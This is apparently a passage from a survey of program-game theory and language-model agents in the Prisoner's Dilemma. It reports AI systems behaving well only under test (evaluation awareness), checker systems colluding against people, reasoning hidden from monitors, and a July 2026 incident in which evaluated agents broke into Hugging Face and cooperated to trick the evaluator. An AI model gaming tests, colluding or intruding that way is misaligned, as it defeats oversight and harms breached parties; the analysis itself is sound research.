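Players with reflective oracles cannot run on real machines, but agents built on large language models can, and researchers already have them play the Prisoner's Dilemma. A language model is a neural network that writes text piece by piece. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. An agent combines the model with a prompt, which gives instructions and task details, and often with tools such as a web browser. The weights, prompt and surrounding software make up an ordinary program that always halts if its output has a maximum length, so language-model agents don't share FairBot's problem with computability.

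### Five assumptions of the models

In a program game, each player receives the other's complete source code. People who use a language model usually see only its outputs, and even published weights are a poor substitute for source code. Lin, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) that feeding one network's weights into another would take too much computation. It is also unclear what the other network could learn from them, since different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour.

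Access to a model's weights reveals more than its outputs alone. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights are public, that played 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against each of five fixed strategies. After each sentence of the model's written reasoning, the researchers measured the probability it gave to a type of opponent and how likely it was to defect. In one game against an opponent that always cooperated, the probability of defection rose sharply once the model had identified the opponent. A player with this access might have predicted the defection, although a readable program would have given it much more information.

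The models also assume that each player is one fixed program. A language model agent's behaviour depends on its prompt as well as its model's weights. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), which studies agents that share network capacity or compete as firms, reports that its results depend on the prompt, the context and the exact model. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) says that two agents are exact copies only if they share the same base model at the same numerical precision, the same surrounding software and the same instructions.

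Language models usually pick each piece of text at random from several candidates, but this is a minor difference, since program games allow players to randomise. Tool use is a bigger difference. If an agent searches the web before it acts, its action depends on pages that are not part of its program, so an opponent that has read the whole program still can't predict the action.

FairBot also needs to be able to prove something about its opponent. For a large network, the only obvious proof is to write out the whole calculation, which requires the weights, the exact prompt and the random numbers. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, considers formal verification "hopeless in practice" for general programs written by an adversary.

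It is often unclear what a language-model agent is maximising, which matters for results that depend on payoffs, such as the claim that two FairBots are in equilibrium. The theorems about who cooperates with whom hold whatever the payoffs are, because FairBot's rule doesn't mention them. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, the prompt told agents to maximise their own net utility over several rounds. When they also knew that one agent's gain was not another's loss, they tried to maximise the total instead, so an analyst who took the payoffs from the prompt would have predicted the wrong moves.

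Finally, each player in the basic program game makes a single move. Agents that meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation by rewarding and punishing each other for past moves, even if no agent reads another's code. Cooperation between language-model agents in a repeated game is therefore not evidence of program equilibrium on its own. In a single round, most language-model agents behave as standard game theory predicts. Kundu and colleagues tested nine language models without giving them any information about their opponent, and all except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected essentially every time.

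### Agents that write programs

Language models can write players with readable code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models understand such programs. Their benchmark, SPARC, contains 239 repeated Prisoner's Dilemma programs from a public library. The model reads a program and predicts whether it will cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. Running the program then shows whether the prediction was right.

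A model could guess the answer from a name such as "TitForTat", so Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner removed the comments and made two further versions of each program. One replaces the class names, which usually name the strategy, and the other scrambles every name in the code. The table shows the accuracy of four of the twelve models.

| Model | Original names | Class names replaced | All names scrambled |
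|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best models scored only a few percentage points lower when all the names in the code were meaningless, so they must have followed its logic. Programs that randomise were harder to predict. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher. But SPARC is easier than FairBot's task, because the opponent in the test always cooperates, so simulating ten rounds gives the answer. The model's prediction also doesn't affect what the program does.

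Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. Each run had ten stages. In every stage, both agents described a strategy in words and turned it into a Python program, which received the other program's source code and played ten rounds. Before writing the next program, each agent could read its opponent's last one and see the results so far. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players got 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected, while a lone defector got 5 and the other player got 0. The agents also played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains one point by taking a coin of its own colour and loses two when its opponent takes a coin of that colour.

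Each agent was told to maximise its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, or to use deception where it helped. Each pairing played ten runs. All three types generally did best against the cooperative agents, but the deceptive agents earned little more than their opponents.

The programs used the opponent's source code most in the first stage and far less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents dropped the parts that analysed code and settled on simple rules like Tit for Tat, which need only the history of moves. The agents still adapted to each other, mostly between stages, when they rewrote their programs. GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of the programs written after the first stage as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous program. Repeated moves offered an easier way to cooperate than analysing source code, so the experiment doesn't show whether these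 agents would write something like FairBot for a game with a single move.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated what would happen in a population where the more successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, the agents that maximised their payoff took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. The paper describes these results as approximate program equilibria, but the calculation compares only three sets of instructions, not all the programs a player could submit. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that they studied only two-player games with perfect transparency, that the models may have learned well-known strategies from their training data, and that they did not formally verify any programs.

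### Judgement in place of proof

Lin and colleagues use a language model as an "approximate interpreter" of the opponent's code, an idea they credit first to Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner. The model reads the opponent's program and writes a program in response, which then plays the game. The model receives written feedback on the payoffs and on whether the code ran correctly, and revises its program. The players take turns, each responding to the other's latest program.

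Lin and colleagues tested this process and report that it solves several standard coordination games and Level-Based Foraging, a cooperative task on a grid. These games do not test whether a player can avoid being exploited. In the driving game, for example, neither player gains by misleading the other.

Lin and colleagues present their method as relaxing FairBot's demand for proof. They cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. A language model is a program, so the theorem applies to it too. It can always give an answer, but some of its answers will be wrong. Bounded FairBot also misjudges some opponents, but it never mistakes a defector for a cooperator.

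Suppose instead that a player cooperates whenever a language model predicts that its opponent will, and that the model mistakes a particular defecting program for a cooperator with probability e. Against that program, the player gets 1 − e on average and the defector gets 1 + 2e. If e is 0.12, the defector gets 1.24, less than the 2 it could get by cooperating with a player that recognises cooperators. Occasional random errors therefore do not necessarily remove the incentive to cooperate.

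The opponent chooses which program the language model has to read, and can try thousands of versions in private before submitting one that the model nearly always misreads. With e = 0.9, the defector gets 2.8. A benchmark score such as 88% is an average over programs that nobody wrote to fool the model, so it doesn't limit how high e can be for the worst program. FairBot's guarantee, by contrast, holds for every opponent, because there is no valid proof that a defecting program cooperates.

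The argument for self-cooperation also fails. When two copies of the language-model player meet, predictions of mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both self-fulfilling. Löb's theorem guarantees that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself because FairBot is certain to act on a proof. No comparable theorem determines which prediction a language model will make.

Glass reports this ambiguity in a game whose strategies are documents in plain English. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally with the recipient or keeps them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Each of nine documents played dictator once against every document, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions.

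The document closest to FairBot is Mirror, which shares exactly when the recipient would share with it. When Mirror meets its copy, both sharing and taking are consistent with its text, and the language model chose sharing. Glass calls this choice "a disposition of the arena, not a property of any strategy". Mirror took everything from Selfish, the only document that did not share with it, and shared with all the others. Mirror had the highest total score, 59.06, and Selfish had the lowest, 40.43.

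Two other language models reviewed the 81 decisions and agreed with the original on 79 and 78 of them. All the disagreements were over borderline cases, such as whether a document that treats recipients differently counts as reciprocating. Misreadings still matter because a player in this game gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one, so a cooperative strategy that others misread as selfish can lose a lot.

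This tournament is better evidence for language-model interpreters than SPARC is, because its strategies refer to one another. However, one model makes every decision in the tournament, so its prediction of what a document will do only has to match its own later reading of that document. If two companies' agents used different interpreters, one interpreter's prediction might not match the other's reading. The documents also state their rules openly, and Glass's tournaments forbid secret signals that strategies could use to recognise each other.

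### What a player can hide

Duclaux and colleagues model players with partial information about each other. Each player submits a program from a known list. The program receives a belief about the opponent's program instead of its text. This belief assigns a probability to every program on the list and depends on what the opponent submitted. If the belief always identifies the right program, this is an ordinary program game. If the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, it provides no information about the opponent's choice, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action.

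A player has *undetectable deviations* if, whatever program it submits and whatever belief that program receives, some other program would look the same to the opponent and play any action the player wants. Duclaux and colleagues prove the following for equilibria in which players do not randomise:

**If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game.**

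To prove this for the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that Row's program cooperates in some equilibrium. Row could replace it with one that looks the same to Column's program but defects. Column's program would receive the same belief and make the same move, so Row would gain 1. This contradicts the assumption of an equilibrium, so Row must defect in every equilibrium. The same argument applies to Column. Conversely, two DefectBots are in equilibrium whatever the players can observe.

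One opaque player is enough to prevent cooperation in these equilibria. If only Row can deviate undetectably, Row still defects, so Column would get 0 by cooperating and at least 1 by submitting DefectBot.

An agent can easily meet the condition if others know it only through tests. Row can submit a program that behaves well on the test inputs and defects on other inputs. Tests therefore deter defection only if the program cannot tell the real game from a test. Duclaux and colleagues relate this to evaluation awareness, an AI system's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

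They also calculated what happens under partial transparency, using the same eight programs as in their population study. Each program's payoff is 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and its opponent gets −1. Each program computes what it would do against each of the eight, and cooperates if the total probability of facing one it would cooperate with is at least α, the caution level. Bounded FairBot can be exploited under this rule, because its actual opponent may be a program to which it assigned a low probability.

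The beliefs give more weight to programs that resemble the true opponent, either in their moves or in their code. Transparency, t, is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, so t = 0.48 corresponds to 1.44 bits. The table shows the lowest transparency, in steps of 0.01, at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists.

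| Caution α | Beliefs based on behaviour | Beliefs based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When caution is 0.8, beliefs are based on behaviour and transparency is 0.47, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome. When transparency rises to 0.48, full cooperation becomes possible, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread ends in full cooperation, although mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Below the thresholds in the table, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with beliefs based on behaviour, where they never settle and mutual cooperation occurs about a fifth of the time.

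A sudden change is unsurprising in this model. A program switches its action when a probability crosses α, so a small increase in transparency can change several programs' moves at once. The exact figures also depend on a list of eight candidates. Nobody has such a list for language models, so a transparency of 0.48 has no obvious meaning for them.

Duclaux and colleagues note that their thresholds depend on one of the two possible answers to the bounded consistency problem. Under the other answer, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at high caution levels it can also appear at low transparency and disappear at intermediate levels. They have not established whether greater transparency always preserves the outcomes that less transparency allows. They also stress the gap between their "toy programs" and large neural networks, and suggest that research on the internal workings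 of networks could help close it.

Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems that are meant to check one another, where mutual cooperation means collusion against the people who rely on the checks. They therefore treat transparency between the systems as something a designer may want to restrict.

### Cooperation based on similarity

An earlier approach replaces the opponent's source code with a single number. In *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study programs that observe only how much they differ from their opponent. Such a program might cooperate if the difference is below 0.1, for example, and otherwise defect. A changed comment prevents two CliqueBots from cooperating, but it would not prevent these programs from cooperating if the difference were measured suitably. However, the measured difference has to change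 when a program switches from cooperating to defecting, or its opponent can't detect the switch. Kundu and colleagues note that the 2023 paper assumes a credible measure and leaves open how to construct one.

Kundu and colleagues told each of nine language models that it was playing a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an agent with a similarity score between 0% and 100%, and recorded ten decisions at each level. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of decisions, then cooperated less as similarity rose further, until it always defected.

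In their written reasoning, the models mostly aimed for a high payoff for themselves. As similarity rose, they more often used Rapoport's argument that similar players will make the same choice. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat its opponent's choice as independent of its own, which makes defection dominant even at 100% similarity.

Kundu and colleagues model this reasoning with a number b, the probability that the opponent would make the same change of strategy as the player. If both are cooperating, a player who switches to defection expects 1 with probability b and 3 otherwise. The average is 3 − 2b, which is less than the 2 from continuing to cooperate if b is more than ½. If both are defecting, a player who switches to cooperation expects 2b on average, which is more than the 1 from continuing to defect, again if b is more than ½. Full cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium of this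 kind when b is above ½. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues needed a probability of ¾ because they expected an opponent that did not match their choice to do the opposite. Kundu and colleagues offer their model as a description of how language models decide, and accept that someone who counts only causal effects would still defect.

The models paid little attention to where the score came from. In one version of the experiment, the prompt explained that the score measured agreement on a particular set of questions, but it made little difference whether these were about moral dilemmas, everyday interests or other topics. When the score came from random coin tosses or die rolls, only two of the five models in this part of the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4, identified it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. A random score would stay the same if the opponent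 switched to a program that defects, so it cannot reveal any deviation, and the opponent can exploit cooperation based on it.

Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores for these five models and had them play each other. The payoff was 1 each for mutual defection and 2 each for mutual cooperation. The average payoff was 1.73 when the score measured agreement on moral questions, and 1.02 when it measured agreement on the very difficult questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Cooperation depended heavily on who calculated the score. When the models judged their similarity themselves, after reading each other's answers and explanations for the same exam, the average rose to 1.62. They had answered the questions quite differently, but rated each other as similar after reading the explanations.

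Kundu and colleagues cite other follow-up work in which agents infer similarity from past interactions or are told whether their opponent will reach the same conclusion. When agents were told this, cooperation depended on whether they expected to reason the same way, not on whether they were the same model.

### The incident of July 2026

Duclaux and colleagues begin their paper with a real case of cooperation among AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and published a report in August. According to Duclaux and colleagues' summary of the METR and OpenAI reports, the agents worked together towards the shared goal of tricking the evaluator.

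Some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Duclaux and colleagues describe this as apparently irrational for the individual agent and compare it with cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They use the incident to ask how such cooperation comes about, then present program games as one form of cooperation that game theory can explain, without claiming that the agents were playing one.

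Whether the agents faced a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on their payoffs, which nobody knows. If each agent cared only about its own score, ending its run early was a sacrifice. If all the agents wanted the group to trick the evaluator, an agent that gave up its run to get useful information was pursuing its own goal and faced no dilemma.

The agents could also cooperate in ways that the program game leaves out, by passing on information and responding to what others had found. Their similarity may also have helped them cooperate, since agents from one company may run on the same or related models and have similar instructions. None of this requires an agent to read another's source code or prove anything about its behaviour.

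The incident is therefore weak evidence for these models, although it shows that AI agents can cooperate in ways their developers did not intend. The evidence would be stronger if agents helped only those they expected to reciprocate, and stopped helping when they could no longer tell which ones would. An experimenter could test for this by giving agents the same task and means of communication, and varying only how much they could learn about one another's instructions and reasoning. If Duclaux and colleagues' results carry over to language models, agents should cooperate less when they have less of this information.

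## Arguments for and against learning from idealised agents

Current AI systems meet few of the assumptions behind FairBot, so no theorem about FairBot applies to them directly. Researchers still give several reasons for studying such agents. These reasons rest on different premises, so an objection that defeats one may not affect another.

### FairBot as a counterexample

Classical game theory both predicts and recommends defection in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Barasz and colleagues asked whether cooperation could nevertheless be justified between rational players, and their answer amounts to this argument:

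1. Two FairBots cooperate in a single round.
2. FairBot is a reasonable choice for a rational player, since no opponent can exploit it and nobody gains by replacing it when the opponent is another FairBot.
3. Rational players who can read each other's source code can therefore cooperate in a single round.

One example is enough to refute the claim that something never happens, so it doesn't matter whether any real system resembles FairBot. For this reason, Levine calls the theorem a "proof of concept".

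No program computes FairBot, so a critic can object that the example is impossible. However, bounded FairBots are real programs, and Critch's bounded theorem shows that they also cooperate once their budgets are large enough. A critic can also point out, correctly, that the case for defection was always about players who choose independently and still holds for them, so FairBot does not refute it in that setting. FairBot does show how much the case for defection depends on independence, which is easy to overlook when the players are people who cannot read each other's minds.

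Barasz and colleagues go slightly further and write that their results support some of the intuitions behind "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's name for Rapoport's line of reasoning. Hofstadter thought players would cooperate if they knew that they were similarly able thinkers. The theorem gives little support to that view, because FairBot needs a proof of what its opponent will do, and knowing that the opponent is equally clever doesn't provide one. Barasz and colleagues themselves call Hofstadter's claim controversial and replace it with the stronger assumption that each player has some ability to predict the other.

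A possibility result also doesn't establish how often the outcome occurs. The economist Robert Sugden compares models to imaginary worlds from which we generalise to the real one, much as we might generalise from several cities to another. We should trust the conclusion only as far as the imaginary world is credible, given what we know about how things work. A world of programs that halt after a long proof search is credible in this sense, even if they would need too much computation to run in practice. A world where rivals always give each other complete and accurate source code is less credible.

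### Solving the problem with unlimited computation first

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and argued correctly that there was a person inside it. He also claimed to know that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position. *Unbounded analysis*, an online article about theorising with unlimited computing power, contrasts Poe with Claude Shannon. In 1950 Shannon described how a program could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation of the game. The search is finite because games that go too long without progress end in a draw. No computer could finish it, and it took another 47 years and several new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But Shannon, unlike Poe, knew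 what kind of work the machine had to do.

The general argument for studying idealised agents is that a program that solves a problem on a real computer would also solve it on one with unlimited computing power. Anyone who cannot describe a solution for the unlimited computer therefore has no solution for the real one either. So theorists should look for a solution for the unlimited computer first, while they can ignore speed.

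The last step does not quite follow. The premise implies that anyone with a practical solution also has an unlimited one, but they may find both at once by building something that works. Engineers built steam engines before there was a theory of thermodynamics, and AI researchers built language models without first describing an ideal one.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) defend the study of idealised agents in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* because they are concerned with reliability more than capability. They cite an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers, so the circuit oscillated only because those computers were nearby. Good performance in tests is therefore weak evidence of good performance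 in unfamiliar conditions, and Soares and Fallenstein want a theory that explains why an algorithm decides well. They think that people who cannot state what the best decision is in theory are "probably not ready" to write heuristics for finding it in practice. They also discuss the possibility that people will need the heuristics before the theory is complete.

A theorist who runs no code can make mistakes that a programmer would notice. *Unbounded analysis* describes someone who uses a symbol for the "ideal goodness" of a chess move without ever specifying how to calculate it. The work looks exact, but anyone who tried to program it would get stuck there. The article also warns against assuming away the problem being studied. For example, a theorist studying how an AI system could trust a successor it designs might assume that the system can simulate the successor exactly. The system would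 then have to be larger than its successor, but the interesting question is how it could trust a successor at least as capable as itself.

The article's remedy is to ask whether one could write code that would run on an impossibly large computer without an oracle. Shannon's method and bounded FairBot pass this test, but the original FairBot fails because it needs a halting oracle. The practical player therefore exists even though the idealised one doesn't. This is consistent with the article's premise because the two players have different tasks. FairBot must find every proof of its opponent's cooperation, however long, while bounded FairBot is allowed to miss some. So we learn little about players with easier tasks by proving that nobody can build the ideal player.

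The philosopher Michael Weisberg's work on idealisation helps separate two kinds of simplification in these models. In Galilean idealisation, theorists simplify a problem to make it manageable and expect to remove the simplifications later. In minimalist idealisation, they keep only the few factors that produce an effect and do not plan to add the rest back. Barasz and colleagues treat unlimited proof search as Galilean, since they claim that all their theorems have bounded versions, a claim that can be checked in later work. Transparency, by contrast, is the factor that produces cooperation in the model, so a theorist can reasonably keep it in its purest form to explain how cooperation arises. But the explanation applies to a real system only if that system is transparent enough for the mechanism to work.

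### Whether capable systems approach the ideal

The wiki entry *Modal combat* called players with a halting oracle a useful proxy for superintelligence. Behind such remarks is the idea that systems will come closer to the ideal as they improve:

1. Mistakes lower a player's payoff, so designers and competition tend to eliminate them.
2. More capable systems can compute more and make fewer mistakes.
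3. An idealised player is what remains when there are no mistakes left.
4. Results about the idealised player will therefore be approximately true of very capable systems.

The third premise assumes there is one ideal to approach. Even among modal agents, where every match has a definite result, no player is best against all opponents. Decision theorists also disagree about what counts as a mistake, so a system can have fewer mistakes by one standard and more by another. Soares and Fallenstein report that many think a rational player should defect even against an exact copy of itself, while others think it should cooperate because the two are bound to act alike.

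An agent with unlimited computation can also behave differently from agents with large but finite budgets. In matching pennies, every program that always halts loses to some opponent, so extra computation brings it no closer to always winning. Bounded FairBot may cooperate with CupodTrollBot at every large budget, although unlimited versions of the two players would not cooperate. An argument from convergence therefore needs a proof that the behaviour converges.

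Another objection is that better methods are often more complicated. The school method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps and a few lines of code. Methods that take about n^2.8 steps are harder to describe, and those that take about n^2.4 are much harder still. If intelligence is similar, more capable systems may look less like a player with a one-line rule. But all these methods produce the same table, so a simple description of *what* a system does can remain correct even as its workings become more complicated. This reply is adequate for a chess program, whose opponent sees only its moves, but less convincing for program games, where an opponent must prove something about the workings before it can cooperate.

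Greater capability may even make the conditions that FairBot needs less likely. Levine notes that new models are increasingly able to reason without writing down their steps, which makes them harder for people to monitor. If this continues, systems will become harder to analyse even as they get better at analysing others.

However, designers could decide to make systems more transparent. Critch et al. discuss models of partly transparent players that rest on strong assumptions about rationality. They suspect these assumptions are unrealistic for present systems and institutions, but suggest that the models' attractive results could encourage people to build players that satisfy the assumptions. The ideal would then be a goal for designers rather than a forecast. Whether it is a good goal depends on who benefits, since Levine and Duclaux et al. both point out that transparent AI systems could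 also use their transparency to collude against people.

At least one precise result concerns a limited reasoner that improves over time. A logical inductor, which Levine describes as a possible tool for players who have not yet found a proof, assigns each mathematical sentence a price between 0 and 1, as if the sentence were a share that pays 1 if it is true. The prices change daily as a slow process proves more theorems. By definition, no trader who computes in polynomial time and risks only a bounded amount can make an unlimited profit from these prices. A player could use the price of "my opponent cooperates" as its degree of confidence. Unlike the definitions of FairBot and AIXI, the definition of a logical inductor includes limits on computation. But the condition on profits applies over an unlimited number of days, so a player cannot use it to judge how far to trust the price on the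 day of the game.

### Is rationality like momentum or like fitness?

In September 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo described an outlook that he thought many supporters of this research shared, which he called "realism about rationality". On this view, reasoning and intelligence are "more like momentum than like fitness". A physicist can define momentum with a short equation and prove things about it. Biologists find fitness indispensable, but they can't write an equation that gives an organism's fitness in terms of simpler traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its environment. If rationality is like fitness, a neat theory of the ideal agent may not exist, and the search for an ideal decision theory may be misguided.

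*Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki entry on the debate, includes "something like" in its title because the participants disagree even about what they disagree about. Some supporters of idealised models replied that they did not need rationality to be like momentum. Biologists study fitness with models that falsely assume that generations never overlap and that all members of a population are equally likely to mate with each other, yet these models have helped to explain how populations change. Others defended the search for simple laws by comparing it to astronomy. Early astronomers wrongly believed that planets move in perfect circles, but the people who found the right curves continued their search for a mathematical law. Ngo answered that planets are unusually easy to describe mathematically. A sociologist studying happiness might spend years on elegant equations with unjustified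 assumptions and learn less than from experiments.

Ngo later narrowed his objection, accepting that a theory of intelligence might be possible but doubting that it would make sense at the limit of perfect rationality. Similarly, one organism can be fitter than another even though "perfect fitness" has no clear meaning. Some results about players support this doubt. Each modal agent is a precisely defined formula, yet attempts to define the best one failed. The objection does not apply to FairBot, because its definition does not involve perfection. Ngo's objection is therefore strongest against the idea that capable systems converge on an ideal, and it does not affect the argument from possibility.

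Ngo has since written that he changed his position dramatically and now holds a view very close to the one he criticised. This doesn't refute the original objection, which others still find persuasive.

### Surprises in fully specified games

Critch and colleagues draw a more cautious lesson from the same players. Each of their games is a single match between two short programs with nothing hidden, and people still predict the wrong outcome. Two CUPODs, which defect only if they can prove that the opponent will defect, seem certain to cooperate, but they defect against each other when their budgets for proof search are large. Companies and governments will build longer programs that their designers know less about, so designers should not trust their intuition about how such systems will behave together. Critch and colleagues mention the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices,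 as a case where automated systems may have surprised the people who built them.

They add that this causes difficulties for program equilibrium. Two designers are in equilibrium if neither would gain by submitting another program, which suggests that they understand what their programs will do. Critch and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to model designers as being in equilibrium if they cannot foresee the result of a single match. They therefore want theorists to study the matches first, and hope that the theory will eventually predict more than practitioners could by intuition.

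The choice of examples weakens this argument. Critch and colleagues collected these matches because they are surprising, and many other matches turn out as expected. The surprises also come mostly from players that search for proofs about themselves. Players that simulate each other are easier to understand, and Levine reports that their supporters consider them less "mind-bending". People may be bad at predicting proof searches but good at predicting the systems they actually build. A more complicated system also isn't necessarily harder to predict, since a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following any of its molecules.

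The argument is still persuasive in a weaker form. Anyone who claims that a group of AI systems will behave predictably needs more evidence than knowledge of each system's rule. Even experts can get this wrong, as Critch and colleagues did when they gave the wrong answer to an exercise about DIMCID that they had marked as easy.

This warning also applies to the hopeful reading of FairBot. FairBot and CUPOD both fit the description "cooperates with those who cooperate", but two FairBots cooperate and two CUPODs defect. Transparent and fair-minded agents therefore do not always cooperate, because the outcome depends on what they try to prove and what they do if they can't prove it.

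People who delegate decisions to AI agents might not need to predict how those agents will play. Levine describes work by Oesterheld and Conitzer on changing the actions and incentives that people give their agents. Even without a prediction, some changes can guarantee that nobody does worse than if the agents had played the original game. The guarantee relies on assumptions about how the outcomes of the changed game correspond to those of the original. The agents therefore need not be ideally rational, but someone would have to check the assumptions for real agents.

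### Conclusions that depend on the idealisation

A correct theorem can mislead people about the world if they forget its assumptions. Aumann's agreement theorem, for example, concerns two ideally rational people who start from the same beliefs. It shows that if their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on, then those probabilities must be equal. People have cited it in ordinary arguments as if it showed that reasonable people could never agree to disagree. But real people rarely start from the same beliefs, and could not carry out all the reasoning the theorem requires if they did.

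One online post on this problem imagines a team with a computer-checked proof that its training method will produce a safe AI system. The team's equations treat training as a smooth process, but real training proceeds in small jumps. At a point where a tiny difference decides which way training continues, one of these jumps carries the system to the wrong side, and it becomes dangerous. The proof contains no mistake, but it doesn't describe the training that took place.

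*Why theorems a brief defence*, an online discussion, replies to this kind of worry. Suppose someone proves that a program will always accept correction from its operators in a world that obeys Newton's laws. Our world obeys quantum mechanics, but the proof could still be strong evidence about the program, depending on the details. One should then try to weaken its assumptions and check whether the more general theorem fits the real world. Another participant objects that only gradual development, with feedback at every step, can make AI safe, since any plan made entirely in advance will miss something crucial.

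Both examples involve false assumptions, but the harm a false assumption does depends on how sensitive the result is to it. Describing a computer's parts with Newton's physics instead of a better theory introduces a small error that makes little difference to the conclusion about how the computer works. In the training example, a small error reverses the conclusion. One can sometimes calculate how sensitive a result is to its idealisations.

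Soares and Fallenstein discuss two cases that look equally unrealistic. In one, a player meets an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they argue that the player should cooperate. They anticipate the objection that people seldom meet exact copies, and reply that an opponent who takes the same action 90% of the time would be enough. With these payoffs, any probability of matching above ¾ leads to the same advice, as it did for the agents of Meulemans and colleagues. The objection that one player's choice does not cause the other's applies equally to perfect and imperfect copies.

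The other case is about blackmail. An agent that trades shares believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts perfectly whether the agent would pay if asked. The researcher demands $100 million if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The researcher explains this arrangement in the demand.

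Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. After the demand arrives, paying would indicate that there is no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing would indicate a scandal and a loss of $150 million. The theory therefore recommends paying, even though paying cannot prevent a scandal. An agent that always pays loses an average of $100.2 million, because it almost always receives the demand, whereas one that always refuses loses an average of only $0.6 million, all from the possible scandal.

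If the researcher predicts correctly only 90% of the time, whatever the agent would do, then a demand that the agent refuses is far more likely to result from a wrong prediction than from a scandal. The chance of a scandal is then about 3.5%, so refusing costs about $5 million on average, and evidential decision theory recommends refusing too. It recommends paying only if the researcher is right more than about 99.8% of the time.

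The blackmail case therefore depends on an almost perfect predictor, unlike the case of the copy. Soares and Fallenstein can still use both, because they want a procedure that finds the best decision in every possible situation, and a single failure is enough to reject a candidate. But the version with a perfect predictor would mislead someone who wants to know how an evidential agent would fare against real blackmailers.

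Ariel Rubinstein, who studied automata in repeated games, instead compares economic models to fables, which can teach something about life although nobody believes the events took place. On this view, FairBot is a story about making cooperation depend on what one can verify, and readers must judge where the lesson applies. This answers the complaint that the model is unrealistic, but it also means that the model alone cannot support a forecast, such as a claim that AI systems will collude once they can read each other's code.

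### Three tests of whether a result transfers

Three questions help to decide how much a particular result tells us about real systems:

- Does a version with limited computation reach the same conclusion?
- Does the conclusion survive changes to arbitrary choices in the model, such as the programming language or the way of encoding programs as numbers?
- Does the real system meet the assumptions closely enough, given how sensitive the conclusion is to them?

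A result needs to pass only the first of these tests to show that programs *can* cooperate, but it has to pass all three to support a forecast about real systems. The last test also can't be applied until someone specifies the system. Critch and colleagues, for instance, want to apply their results to human institutions as well as software. A company's bylaws are easier to read than a neural network, but people interpret them, so a rival cannot prove what the company will do.

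The table applies the tests to four results, with language-model agents that belong to different companies as the real system.

| Result | Limited computation | Arbitrary choices | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CliqueBots cooperate in equilibrium | passes; the program is short and fast | fails; one changed comment is enough | fails unless they run identical, verifiable code |
| Two FairBots cooperate | passes above some unknown budget | passes | fails; no practical way to prove what they will do |
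| Two PrudentBots cooperate, and PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot | appears to pass with PA+1 for one search; undecided if both use the same axioms | partly; the choice of axioms matters | fails for the same reason as FairBot |
| Players reach a Nash equilibrium | depends on the game | partly; many games have several equilibria | often passes in simple games |

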